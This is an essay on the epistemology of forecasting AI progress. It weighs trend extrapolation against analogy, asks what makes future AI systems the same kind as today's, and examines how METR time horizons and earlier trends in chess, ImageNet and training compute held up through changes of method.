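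One objection is that the flat curve contains an arbitrary date. Goodman anticipated this kind of objection and replied that someone who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words a person starts with. He favored "green" because, unlike "grue", it has a long history of use in successful predictions. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that green things form a natural kind and grue things don't. Norton objects that no general theory identifies natural kinds, and that scientists find them by looking at the central terms of their best theories. AI researchers have no accepted theory of why horizons grow, so Quine's answer doesn't help them much yet.

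What counts as simple depends on the subject, which weakens the reply that the steady curve is simpler. Astronomers who fit a path to a comet's positions try a parabola first, then an ellipse, then a hyperbola. People who study tides start with a set of waves whose periods match the tides' physical causes. In Norton's view, they choose these curves because of what they know about comets and tides, and a straight line would be a poor starting point for either.

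Galileo's study of falling bodies gives an example of a fact that is enough to justify extending a trend. He found that the distances a body falls in successive equal intervals of time are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7, and that this ratio stays the same whatever unit of time he used. Doubling the unit, for example, combines neighbouring intervals, so the distances become 4, 12, 20 and 28, which are still in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. The sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, which is 1 followed by the odd primes, fails this test because it gives 4, 12 and 24, or 1 to 3 to 6. Norton reports a more general result: the ratios survive every change of unit only if the distance fallen in interval t is proportional to t^p − (t − 1)^p. The first measured ratio, 1 to 3, then fixes p, because 2^p − 1 = 3 gives p = 2, and the odd numbers follow.

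A comparable fact about AI would be that progress doesn't depend on the date, so any two periods of equal length multiply the horizon by the same factor. Among smooth curves, only an exponential has this property. But METR's own figures show a doubling time less than half as long for models since 2024 as for the whole record since 2019, so equal periods haven't multiplied the horizon equally.

Nobody believes in the sudden stop of June 2027, but a more realistic rival causes the same trouble. Suppose the horizon follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,000 hours. Whenever the exponential gives a value e, this curve gives

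1,000 × e / (1,000 + e)

When the exponential is at 40 hours, the S-curve is at 38.5, a difference too small for METR to detect given its wide confidence intervals for the best models. Two years later, the exponential gives about 4,000 hours and the S-curve about 800. METR has seen no slowdown, but that is evidence only against curves that should have slowed by now.

The forecaster therefore has to choose between the curves by looking at what produces them. Someone who knows which chips the companies have ordered has a reason to expect compute to keep growing for a year or so. A law limiting training runs from July 2027, or evidence that developers were running out of checkable tasks for reinforcement learning, would be a reason to take the flat curve seriously. Without such facts, the forecaster has no reason to favour June 2027 over any other month.

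Even a steady trend can still break. A break is unlikely in any particular month, but the risk accumulates over time. As an illustration, a trend with a 2 percent chance of breaking each month would have a 38 percent chance of breaking within two years. A later section looks at how often trends in other technologies have broken.

Facts about the process that produces a trend are often trends themselves. A forecaster who expects longer horizons because spending will grow has to explain that growth too. The explanation can use different evidence, such as signed contracts and company finances, so the argument isn't circular. But at some point it relies on an assumption that nobody has checked.

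### Whether analogies need facts too

Norton applies his theory to analogy in the same way, using Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon as an example. Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, grow, and join the advancing bright part, just as the sun lights mountain peaks on Earth before it reaches the plains. He concluded that the moon has mountains and calculated that the highest rose about four miles. In Norton's reconstruction, the likeness between Earth and the moon contributes little to the inference. Galileo relied on the claim that the moving patches were shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, from which the height follows by the geometry of triangles. The shadows on a person's nose as it turns towards a lantern would have served as well as those on the Alps.

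Norton calls such a claim the fact of analogy. Once it is established, the moon is one more lit object, and the reasoner is generalising within a kind. Analogies without such a fact have badly misled people. Galileo's comparison suggested that the moon's large dark areas were seas, but they contain no water. Nineteenth-century physicists reasoned that light, being a wave, must travel through some medium as sound does, but relativity later made that medium unnecessary.

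If Norton's account is the whole story, extrapolation and analogy don't differ in their logic, since either is good when a fact supports it. Bartha accepts that no universal formula can sort good analogies from bad, but he thinks Norton's account fits only some analogies. People often use an analogy before they know any general fact connecting the two cases, in the hope of finding one. A mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area among rectangles with a given perimeter may reasonably guess that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area, though a theorem covering both comes later, if at all. Physicists once looked for whole-number ratios in the frequencies of light that hydrogen gives off, because tuning forks and strings vibrate in such ratios. The idea failed, but Bartha thinks it was worth trying, even though nobody had independent evidence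 that atoms behave like tuning forks.

Bartha seems right about how people come up with ideas, but his defence of analogy is of limited use for forecasting, because it yields hypotheses to test and a forecaster needs probabilities. Erdil's argument from the brain and evolution shows the problem. No established law covering both brains and computers connects the number of operations a system performs with what it can do, so on Norton's view the comparison is unjustified. On Bartha's view it may well be worth investigating. Neither view supplies a probability, and Erdil gets one only by assuming an even spread.

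Trends pose a difficulty for Norton's theory. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends the theory, cites the philosopher Thomas Kelly's suggestion that critics look for inductions that seem rational even though the reasoner knows no relevant local facts. METR's chart provides a good candidate, because it seems sensible for someone who knows nothing about chips or training to look at it and expect the next leading model to land near the line. Norton holds that facts can license an induction even if the person making it doesn't know them. That may answer the objection, but the person with the chart still can't use an unknown fact to decide between the steady curve and the S-curve. The choice hardly matters for predicting the next model, because the curves are still close together, but it matters a great deal for predicting 2028.

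### Long series and hand-picked classes

Forecasters often group trends and analogies together as "the outside view", which originally meant only forecasting from a reference class. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists what people around him had come to mean by the phrase, including reference classes and trend extrapolation, but also averaging several methods, deferring to surveys, and distrusting a claim because it sounds weird. He thinks only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and that the other methods get undeserved credibility from the name. He asks people to drop the phrase and name the method they are using.

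His replacement list has separate entries for trend extrapolation and analogy. He describes analogy as a reference class with "lower standards", since the sample can be small and the similarities weak. But trend extrapolation also appears on his list of things people call "the inside view", which means reasoning from the details of a case. It belongs there whenever someone argues for extending one trend instead of another. Someone who forecasts AI from training compute must believe that compute drives progress, and a critic can reject that belief while accepting all the data.

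One commenter on the post defended the old terms, saying that the outside view is based on patterns and the inside view on mechanisms. This distinction is useful for describing how an argument begins, but it fails when a forecaster has to choose how a trend will continue. Several continuations fit the same past pattern, and only a view about mechanisms can help the forecaster choose between them.

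Kokotajlo credits the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with pointing out that people present analogies as reference classes. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky proposed that a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. He argued that the experiments in which the outside view did well had people predict another case of the same kind, such as how late they would get this year's Christmas presents, based on how late they got them in other years. Good forecasters also take a series that has followed a straight line for 20 years and extend it for another five, allowing for the chance that it breaks. Yudkowsky contrasts this with choosing five historical events that ended the same way and declaring that a sixth belongs with them.

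METR's trend does fairly well by this rule. The systems on the chart range from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to agents that work through long software projects, so a system from 2028 could be very different from today's and still not stand out. But this variety also makes the rule easy to pass. Almost anything would fit in a class that contained a bicycle, a bank and a whale, but that class would be too mixed to support a prediction. The rule catches some bad reference classes but can miss those that are too varied.

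Yudkowsky's example of a good series is also much longer than METR's. It covers 20 years and is extended by five, a quarter of its length. He doesn't offer that proportion as a limit, but applied to METR's record, which begins in 2019, it would allow an extension of a little under two years. A forecaster who prefers the faster doubling time has to start the line in 2024, which would reduce the extension to about eight months.

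Another commenter replied that even the Christmas forecast requires judgement, since this year isn't a random draw from past years. The forecaster has to assume that nothing important has changed, which is just an easier version of the judgement that AI forecasts require.

Yudkowsky had debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson pointed out that farming and then industry had each made the economy grow far faster. If AI brought a third such change, he suggested, the economy might double in weeks instead of years. Yudkowsky called such comparisons surface analogies. He argued that two things that look alike will behave alike only if similar causes are at work in both, and he saw no reason to think that machines able to improve their own design shared their causes with farms or factories. For events without close precedents, he recommended a "weak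 inside view", in which people reason from causes but draw only rough, qualitative conclusions.

Hanson answered that everyone has to compare unlike things. Any theory leaves out some details so that people can apply what they learned in one place to another, and he preferred theories that had already proved useful elsewhere, as economists' growth models had. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks causal reasoning avoids comparison, because a causal account of self-improving machines also takes its idea of improvement from cases people have seen.

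Even with this reply, two historical transitions are not a good sample. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post said that calling Hanson's model "the outside view" overstated the strength of the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky's emphasis on shared causes agrees with Norton's theory, but the weak inside view has a serious drawback for forecasters, who can use it to predict that growth will speed up without learning whether a doubling will take three months or three years. METR's trend line at least gives a figure that later measurements can contradict.

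### A difference of degree

Hanson's reply and the comment about Christmas presents both suggest that extrapolation and analogy are the same activity, using closer or more distant cases. Much of the evidence supports this. Kokotajlo defines analogy by sample size and closeness of similarity, and both come in degrees. Galileo's moon began as something to compare with Earth and became another member of a class of lit objects, with no sharp moment when the analogy became an induction.

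A trend puts its data points in order, which most analogies don't. METR has measured a sequence of AI systems, which gives a rate of change. The brain gives a forecaster only one point of comparison, and more facts about the brain don't show which way AI is moving or how fast. A rate also lets forecasters find their errors sooner. If they predict that the time horizon will double every 3.6 months and are badly wrong about the next year, they will find out within the year. Erdil's comparison with the brain gives no similar figure to check each quarter.

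The order of the data helps only within the period METR has measured. Testing twice as many models from 2019 to 2026 would give a more precise doubling time for those years but would not make the S-curve any more or less likely. The confidence interval on a trend line therefore understates the forecaster's uncertainty, because it is valid only if the curve has the right shape and the same process continues.

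Extrapolation therefore does assume a similarity between different things, contrary to the original claim. It assumes that the near future of one process will resemble its recent past, which is usually safer than assuming that machines will resemble brains. The assumption becomes less safe the further ahead the forecaster looks. Using METR's line to predict how next spring's leading model will perform is much like predicting the melting point of another piece of bismuth, with a larger margin of error. By 2035, most of the causes behind the line may have changed. For abilities that no AI system yet has at all, there is no line to extend, and for these Erdil prefers the comparison with the brain.

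## What would make a future AI system the same kind as today's

A chemist who wants to know when a piece of metal will melt can first test whether it is bismuth. A forecaster can't test an AI system that nobody has built, and still has to decide whether it will belong with the systems METR has measured. That depends on what makes two AI systems the same kind. There are three plausible criteria:

- On the structural criterion, two systems are the same kind if developers build them alike, with the same network design, training method and materials.
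- On the functional criterion, they are the same kind if they do the same tasks, so that researchers can score them on the same tests.
- On the causal criterion, they are the same kind if the same process produces them. What lasts is then the AI industry's output, and individual designs can come and go.

Two things can be the same kind by one standard and different kinds by another. A sailing ship and a steamship have different structures, but they carry the same cargo over the same routes, so anyone can compare their crossing times. If a shipyard switched from building one to building the other, they also came from the same industry.

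### Quine on similarity

W. V. Quine (1969) answers the grue problem by saying that green things are a kind and grue things aren't. On his view, a projectible predicate, one that supports predictions from observed cases to new ones, is true of everything in some kind and of nothing else.

He also thought that the general notion of similarity was scientifically dubious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains that defining similarity as sharing many properties fails unless something limits what counts as a property, because any two things belong together in any number of sets. GPT-2 and the Eiffel Tower, for example, are both human-made and both older than 2020.

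Quine's solution was that sciences replace the general notion of similarity with specific ones as they mature. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says people start with an inborn sense of similarity, probably shaped by natural selection, and later adopt standards from scientific theory. Zoologists, for example, can ask how recently two animals had a common ancestor instead of how alike they look. AI researchers have not agreed on such a standard, but each of the three criteria is a candidate and has a precedent in another field.

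### Built the same way

The structural criterion works well in chemistry. Every atom with 79 protons is gold, and nothing lies between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. Some philosophers think all natural kinds need gaps like this, since otherwise people would have to decide where one kind ends and the next begins. Chemistry also shows how resemblance can mislead. The name "jade" covers two minerals that look alike, and predicting the density of a piece requires knowing which one it is.

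No single property determines an AI system's kind the way proton number determines which element an atom is. Between GPT-2 and today's models, developers changed the size of the networks, the training text, the training methods and the tools, often in small steps. If every change matters, no two models are the same kind and nobody can extend any trend. If all neural networks that learn from data are the same kind, that kind includes image classifiers that couldn't attempt any of METR's tasks. A useful criterion lies somewhere in between, and the forecaster has to choose where.

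Grouping models by how they are built suits scaling laws best. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams each trained many models of different sizes with much the same recipe, so their formulas describe models built in a particular way, and a forecaster knows roughly which changes would make a new model a different kind. METR's chart, by contrast, includes models regardless of the recipe their developers used.

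### Able to take the same tests

Functional kinds group things by what they do. A mousetrap can be a spring, a cage or a sheet of glue. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used money as an example in the 1970s. Strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques have little in common physically, yet economists can generalise about payments made with them.

METR's chart uses a functional criterion, since any system that can attempt the tasks can have a time horizon. It puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by how long they take humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in METR's updated paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. The tests therefore seem to measure something the models share, although part of the correlation probably arises because long tasks are hard for all of them.

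Researchers can check this criterion by running the tests, but two things that can take the same test may develop very differently. Horses and telegraphs both carried messages, and a clerk in the 1840s could have plotted their speeds on one chart. Decades of data about horses would not have helped him predict the telegraph's speed.

### Made by the same process

The philosopher Richard Boyd based his account of kinds on biological species. A tiger born with three legs is still a tiger, so having four legs can't be essential to being one. On Boyd's account, a species is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism links them. Animals inherit traits from their parents, populations interbreed, and the environment removes most unusual traits. For instance, very few people are taller than 2.5 metres, and the disorders that cause extreme height often shorten people's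 lives, so people with them are less likely to have children.

AI companies have mechanisms a little like these. They buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers, copy each other's successful methods and withdraw models that customers have abandoned. By the causal criterion, these mechanisms make the models of 2028 the same kind as today's. Someone who extrapolates a country's wheat yields reasons the same way. Farmers may sow new varieties every decade, but the farms, seed companies and research stations remain.

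Boyd's mechanisms explain why a species stays much the same, but a forecaster needs a mechanism that keeps AI changing at the same rate, and copying between companies doesn't ensure that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Carl Craver's objection that convention partly decides when two mechanisms are of the same kind, and where one ends and another begins. Nobody has a rule for deciding whether an industry that spends ten times as much and gives much of its research to AI agents is still the same mechanism. Under the causal criterion, the forecaster therefore still has to decide what counts as the same kind, but for processes instead of systems.

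Matthew Slater, another philosopher, suggests asking only whether the cluster of properties is stable enough to support predictions, regardless of what keeps it stable. For AI, that amounts to trusting the trend because it has been steady so far, which a forecaster would do without any criterion.

### The extrapolator's circle

All three criteria require knowledge of systems that don't exist yet. Biologists and economists have a milder version of this problem, because they often study one population to learn about another. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes how the philosopher Daniel Steel analysed it in his book *Across the Boundaries*.

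In the easiest method, which Steel calls simple induction, researchers assume that a result carries over unless they have a specific reason to think it won't. Trott points out that this rewards ignorance, because people who know little about the target also know of few differences and so can justify almost any extrapolation. By this rule, someone who knows nothing about AI developers' plans for 2028 would have the strongest justification for extending METR's trend line.

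It seems better to show that the target is similar in the ways that matter, but a researcher who knew enough to show this might already know the answer and not need to extrapolate. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that recent econometric methods have this problem, because they need so much information about the target population that researchers could work out the effect from that information alone.

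Steel's solution is to compare only the steps where important differences are likely. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces on food. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and testing them on people would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species break them down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, only mice detoxified the poison very effectively. The poison also caused the same type of mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers concluded, without tracing the whole path from poison to tumour in a person, that rats were the better guide to humans.

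This worked because humans exist and researchers could study their cells. For AI systems of 2028, the nearest equivalents are unreleased models and early experiments with new training methods. These may show what is coming over the next several months, mostly to people inside the companies, but they are much less informative about systems two years away.

The causal criterion is more useful here than the other two because outsiders can already see part of what will produce the systems of 2028, such as chip orders and data centre construction. They can't yet test those systems or inspect their designs.

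### What METR's line joins together

METR's own series is a good test of the criteria because its systems differ so much. GPT-2 couldn't hold enough text at once to work with the software METR uses to let models run commands, so METR never ran it on the 104 longer tasks and scored it zero on all of them. Kwa and colleagues justify this by noting that a version of GPT-3, a far more capable model, scored zero when tested and often couldn't even write a command in the required format. Removing GPT-2's assumed zeros hardly changes the results.

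GPT-2's two-second horizon thus comes from the 66 short tasks. In one, the model must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the right answer is "credentials.txt". A model that guesses gets a quarter of the multiple-choice tasks right on average. The best recent models, at the other end of the trend line, find the short tasks easy, so their horizons depend almost entirely on tasks that GPT-2 never attempted.

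Human working time is the common measure, but METR didn't record it in quite the same way for every task. Its staff did the short tasks in an app whose timer excluded the general instructions. Outside contractors did most of the longer ones, and on tasks of five to 15 minutes they spent 25 to 75 percent of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. There are also few tasks between about 15 seconds and four minutes, and the models' success rates jump where the two sets meet.

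OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available models, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them on the chart at the originals' release dates. METR also gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1 different software because they seemed to struggle as agents. At each step, o1's software had the model draft a plan, propose six commands and score them, and then ran the best one. A point on the chart therefore represents a model with the software around it.

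The strongest defence of the series is a check by Kwa and colleagues that excluded the short tasks. They projected the 2023 to 2025 trend backwards, and it agreed with the trend since 2019, although it was about 20 percent faster. So the short tasks and the text predictors did not create the trend. But only a few models predate 2023, so a different early path could also have passed the check.

The January 2026 update made the series more mixed. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial software changes, so METR reused their old estimates. It ran o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, before they became unavailable.

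The change of software also had a small effect. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly better with the old software. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new, and o3's was 94 minutes with the old and 78 minutes with the new. On the new tasks, METR found only very minor differences.

By the structural criterion, the trend line already joins different kinds of system. The functional criterion fits only slightly better. Models released close together share many tests, but almost no test can distinguish both GPT-2 and the latest agents from the models nearest to them in time. The causal criterion fits best, because a small group of companies built the systems one after another, using more compute and improved methods each time.

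### Five hard cases

GPT-2 and a modern agent are more alike in structure than their abilities suggest. Both have a network that produces text one token at a time, but the agent has had much more training and has software for using tools. GPT-2 can't attempt most of the agent's tests, though the agent can take GPT-2's. Both come from the same industry, but Kwa and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train the most impressive models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025.

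The next case is one model before and after reinforcement learning teaches it to reason. The two versions share a network but differ in training method, so whether they are structurally the same kind depends on which matters more. Philosophers of chemistry have a similar example, in which a neptunium nucleus decays into plutonium when one of its neutrons becomes a proton. One can say that the same nucleus has survived and changed its kind.

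The model can take the same tests before and after the new training, so the two versions are functionally alike, but they may fail differently. METR's researchers read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which are not two stages of one model but illustrate the difference. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, perhaps because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Whether the two versions are causally the same kind depends on whether the new training is a lasting part of the process. Kwa and colleagues thought this training might explain the faster growth since 2024, and that it could be either a continuing source of gains or a single boost.

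A group of cooperating agents is a different kind of system from a single agent, even if all the agents are copies of one model. Researchers can give a group the same tasks they give single agents, but they might misjudge it because human working time is a poor measure of difficulty for tasks that a group can divide up. None of the original tasks required working with another agent, either. A group's performance also depends on how many copies the developer can afford to run, so training is no longer the main spending that matters.

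A learner that works on a different principle from language models fails the structural criterion by definition. The functional criterion depends on whether it can take the tests. A system that learns by controlling a robot might be very capable but have no measurable horizon. The causal criterion depends on who builds it, since a large AI company might use the same chips, money and staff as for language models, while a small laboratory might use almost none of them.

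The last case is a system that AI agents mostly designed. Its structure and tests could be the same as today's, but the process that produced it would be quite different. Kwa and colleagues name compute and researchers' time as the main inputs to AI research, and they expected AI systems to take over a substantial part of that research once horizons reached tens of hours.

Steel's book describes another process whose results changed its course. A government irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first everyone gained, including poor villagers who worked for wages. But the landowners now had to harvest quickly, and they found it better to rent machines than to hire people. Wages fell, and the custom of holding feasts and paying bonuses to keep workers loyal declined. A projection of wages from the first few seasons would have been wrong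 about the direction.

| Comparison | Built alike? | Same tests? | Same process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and a tool-using agent | Partly | Only the shortest tasks | Yes, with far more compute |
| A model before and after reinforcement learning | Same network, different training | Yes | Yes, if such training keeps producing gains |
| One model and a group of agents | Same members, different whole | Yes, but human time may mislead | Partly, since the number of copies matters too |
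| A language model and a learner on another principle | No | Only if it can take them | Only if the same companies build it with similar resources |
| A system people designed and one AI mostly designed | Possibly | Yes | No |

The criteria conflict most on the last comparison. A forecaster who looked only at designs and test scores would extend the trend, even though a main cause of it had changed.

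### The same for one quantity and different for another

One response is that whether two systems are the same kind depends on the quantity being forecast. Reiss (2017) similarly argues that a difference between two systems matters to a causal claim if it concerns a feature that the causal relation depends on. Differences in digestion matter to whether a substance that poisons one species will poison another, and differences in monetary institutions matter to whether printing money will raise prices.

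Some philosophers think classification works this way in general. In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) attributes to Goodman the view that kinds are relevant for one purpose or another and that little more can be said about them in general. John Dupré, who calls his position promiscuous realism, holds that things fall into many overlapping groups, each real. For example, gardeners count calla lilies as lilies and botanists don't, and neither is mistaken.

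The view fits AI forecasts well. Training compute depends on money, chips and electricity, so it can stay on trend even when a new method changes what a model can do. Suppose a developer trains its next model with five times the compute of the last, as the trend predicts, but uses a new method that raises the model's time horizon from one working week to four. This is two doublings at once, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace. The new model is continuous with its predecessor in compute but discontinuous in behaviour, and asking whether the two are "really" the same kind would tell us nothing more.

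Two measures of progress can diverge even within a single attempt at a task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 77 long tasks that they carry out by typing commands to a computer. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 37 of them, and only 192 of 1,145 attempts by all the models passed. Yet the score for partial progress often rose steadily during attempts that never passed. These are changes within one attempt, so they don't prove that the two measures will also diverge across successive models.

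The main objection to this view is that it lets systems count as the same kind too easily. If the only evidence that systems belong together for predicting horizons is that their horizons fall on a line, calling them a kind adds nothing to the line. By Khalidi's (2013) stricter standard, members of a good category should share important properties that people can project to new cases and use in new generalisations and explanations. John Stuart Mill similarly denied that white things are a natural kind, because hardly anything follows from the fact that snow and chalk are both white.

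One reply draws on Quine's broader idea of a kind, which counts positively charged objects as a kind. A uranium nucleus and a glass rod rubbed with silk are alike in almost no other way, but physicists confidently predict that both will repel a positive charge, because they have a well-tested theory of charge. A grouping based on a narrow similarity can therefore support predictions if people understand why its members share the property in question. Forecasters have something like this understanding of training compute, since they know what a training run consists of and what it costs, but they have no comparable theory of the time horizon.

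People also want to learn more from a forecast than the quantity it predicts. Kwa and colleagues say that their prediction of a one-month horizon applies to software and research tasks, but add that a system with such a horizon may be significantly capable in general, because performance in different areas of AI has improved together in the past. That inference requires the systems to be alike in many respects besides their horizons. METR's own work gives some reason for caution. Its staff could add simple comments to ten files in one of their projects in under five minutes. A contractor who didn't know the project took 93 minutes, and three models failed in all of about 30 attempts. A horizon measured with contractors would not have shown that the models couldn't do a job this simple for METR's staff.

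The relative view is still the most useful of the options, provided that the forecaster names both the quantity and its causes. Someone forecasting training compute can ignore a change of learning principle if developers will run the new method on the same chips and have the same reasons to keep adding more. But it isn't safe to ignore any of the five cases when forecasting time horizons, because nobody yet knows which features of a system make its horizon long.

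## Whether AI trends have survived changes of method

Nobody can examine the AI systems of 2028, but forecasters can look at what happened to earlier trends when developers changed the way they built AI. Several series of measurements run through at least one such change. Whether a trend survived depends on which part of it a forecaster was relying on:

- The level continued if the first systems built by the new method landed about where the old line would have put them, without a jump.
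- The direction continued if the systems kept getting better.
- The rate continued if they kept getting better at the same pace.

Predicting that the systems of 2028 will beat today's depends only on the direction of the trend, but predicting a time horizon of 4,000 hours by November 2028 depends on all three.

### Chess and other algorithms

A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches. Over the decades programmers have replaced the computers and the search methods, and since about 2020 the leading programs have used neural networks instead of handwritten rules to score positions.

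Elo ratings make programs comparable across these changes. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their results, so a player 50 points ahead should score about 57 percent, and one 500 points ahead about 95 percent. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected these ratings for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and found that the best programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades, fairly smoothly until 2008.

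Faster computers seem to explain about half of that gain. A computer six times as fast lets a program search one level deeper, and experiments in the 1970s found that each extra level was worth about 200 points, though less for programs rated above 2,000. Better software explains much of the rest. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 is about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. On one rating list, two new versions of Rybka produced large jumps between 2006 and 2013, while 12 other changes of leader are barely visible.

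AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures jumps by how many years of earlier progress they equal. It finds no jump of ten years or more on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list between 1984 and 2018, but it does find one of four years in 2008. Part of that jump is an artefact, because the association moved some programs to a much faster computer just as Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. Lists that kept their old hardware show a smaller jump. Grace found no further progress between 2008 and 2013.

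These data stop before chess programs began using neural networks to score positions. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading free program, from before and after the change. The old version needs 32 times the computing power to match the new one. An ordinary desktop computer became about eight times faster over the same period, which alone closes 189 points of a gap that the post puts at either 379 or 631 points. Spread over eight years, the gap comes to 47 or 79 points a year, so progress was probably at least as fast as before. But we can't tell from two versions whether the gain came gradually or all at once with the neural network.

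Grace found similar patterns in other areas. Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of head start in Go) a year for three decades, even though programmers switched around 2006 to judging positions by playing out many random games. Progress was much less even from year to year. In a series of matches against young human players, the head start that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but didn't fall at all over another three years. The next section discusses AlphaGo, the best-known jump in Go, which came after Grace's data. The largest number that mathematicians had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, although they changed their main method in the mid-1990s.

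Across the six areas, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, and progress was fairly smooth over periods of a few years. This is weaker evidence than it looks that trends survive changes of method, because Grace mostly recorded results, not the methods that produced them. Progress may also have been smooth because few important changes of method happened while people were measuring.

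### Image recognition in 2012

In the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, programs labelled photographs by their contents. The best error rate was 28.2 percent in the first year and about 25.8 percent in the second. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, got 16.4 percent. (An entry from the same team that also trained on extra images got 15.3 percent, the figure AI Impacts uses elsewhere.) Yann LeCun, a pioneer of this type of network, wrote in an email that Grace quotes that "the entire [computer vision] community was stunned". He also said that the method was well established and that the team won by running it very efficiently on graphics chips, which let them train a model in about a week and try many variations.

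AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the shape assumed for that trend. A straight line in the error rate gives three years. The error rate fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 the next year, which is about four years' progress in one year, or three more than expected. A straight line in the logarithm of the error rate gives four years, and a straight line in one divided by the error rate gives six.

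All three figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity, but they are calculated from an earlier trend of only two points. Any two points lie on a straight line, so nobody can tell how much the results normally varied from year to year. If the 2011 result was unusually poor, the true jump was smaller.

The best ImageNet error rate fell faster after AlexNet than before it. It fell by about 9 percent between 2010 and 2011, and by about 40 percent a year from AlexNet to the 2015 winner, which had an error rate of 3.6 percent. A forecaster who had moved the old trend line down to AlexNet's level and kept its slope would have predicted far too high an error rate for 2015.

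### Training compute around 2010

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) looked at a longer record in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Until about 2010, the compute that researchers used to train notable systems doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as computer chips improved. Then deep learning took off, and the doubling time fell to about six months.

A forecaster in 2010 who extended the old rate by ten years would have expected compute to grow 64-fold. At the new rate, it grows about a millionfold in that time. The forecast would have been right about the direction but useless as an estimate of the amount, because it would have been too low by a factor of about 16,000.

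The break makes sense given what drives compute growth. When budgets hardly change, compute grows about as fast as chips get cheaper. After 2010, researchers found that larger training runs gave better results, and they and their employers spent more on them. Spending hadn't grown much before then, so the earlier data gave no sign of how fast it could grow.

Sevilla's team also identified a third era starting in late 2015, when large companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others. Two years after that analysis, Sevilla and Roldán wrote that training compute had grown at a single rate of four to five times a year since 2010. Whether researchers find a break in a series therefore depends partly on how much data they have and which systems they include.

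### Reasoning models in 2024

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is the change of method with the best data, and it matters most for current forecasts. Several analyses find that progress sped up at around that time:

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scale of Ho and colleagues | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | April 2024 |
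| Epoch index, two lines that must meet | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 8 April 2024 |
| Epoch index, separate lines for reasoning and other models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024, when reasoning models arrived |
| METR time horizons | Doubling about every seven months (since 2019) | Doubling in under four months (since 2024) | 2024 |

The figures in the second row come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which fitted one straight line and then two connected lines to the index's 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. One standard comparison favours the two lines by 5.7 to 1, which implies about an 85 percent chance of a break if a break and no break were equally likely beforehand. The same method dates a 40 percent acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024.

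The acceleration in Epoch's index may have started too early for reasoning models to have caused all of it. Epoch's best estimate for the break is five months before the first reasoning models came out, and even the late end of its 90 percent interval, 19 August 2024, is a few weeks before.

The early date may come from the method, however. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest, using data up to September 2026. The reasoning line starts at 137.3 points in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. The other line is at 132.6 on that date, and the difference of 4.7 points equals about nine months of growth at the older rate. Two lines that have to meet can't show a jump like this, so the closest fit starts the steep line early. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other one in February 2024. A jump in September followed by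 faster growth would therefore appear as a bend in the spring.

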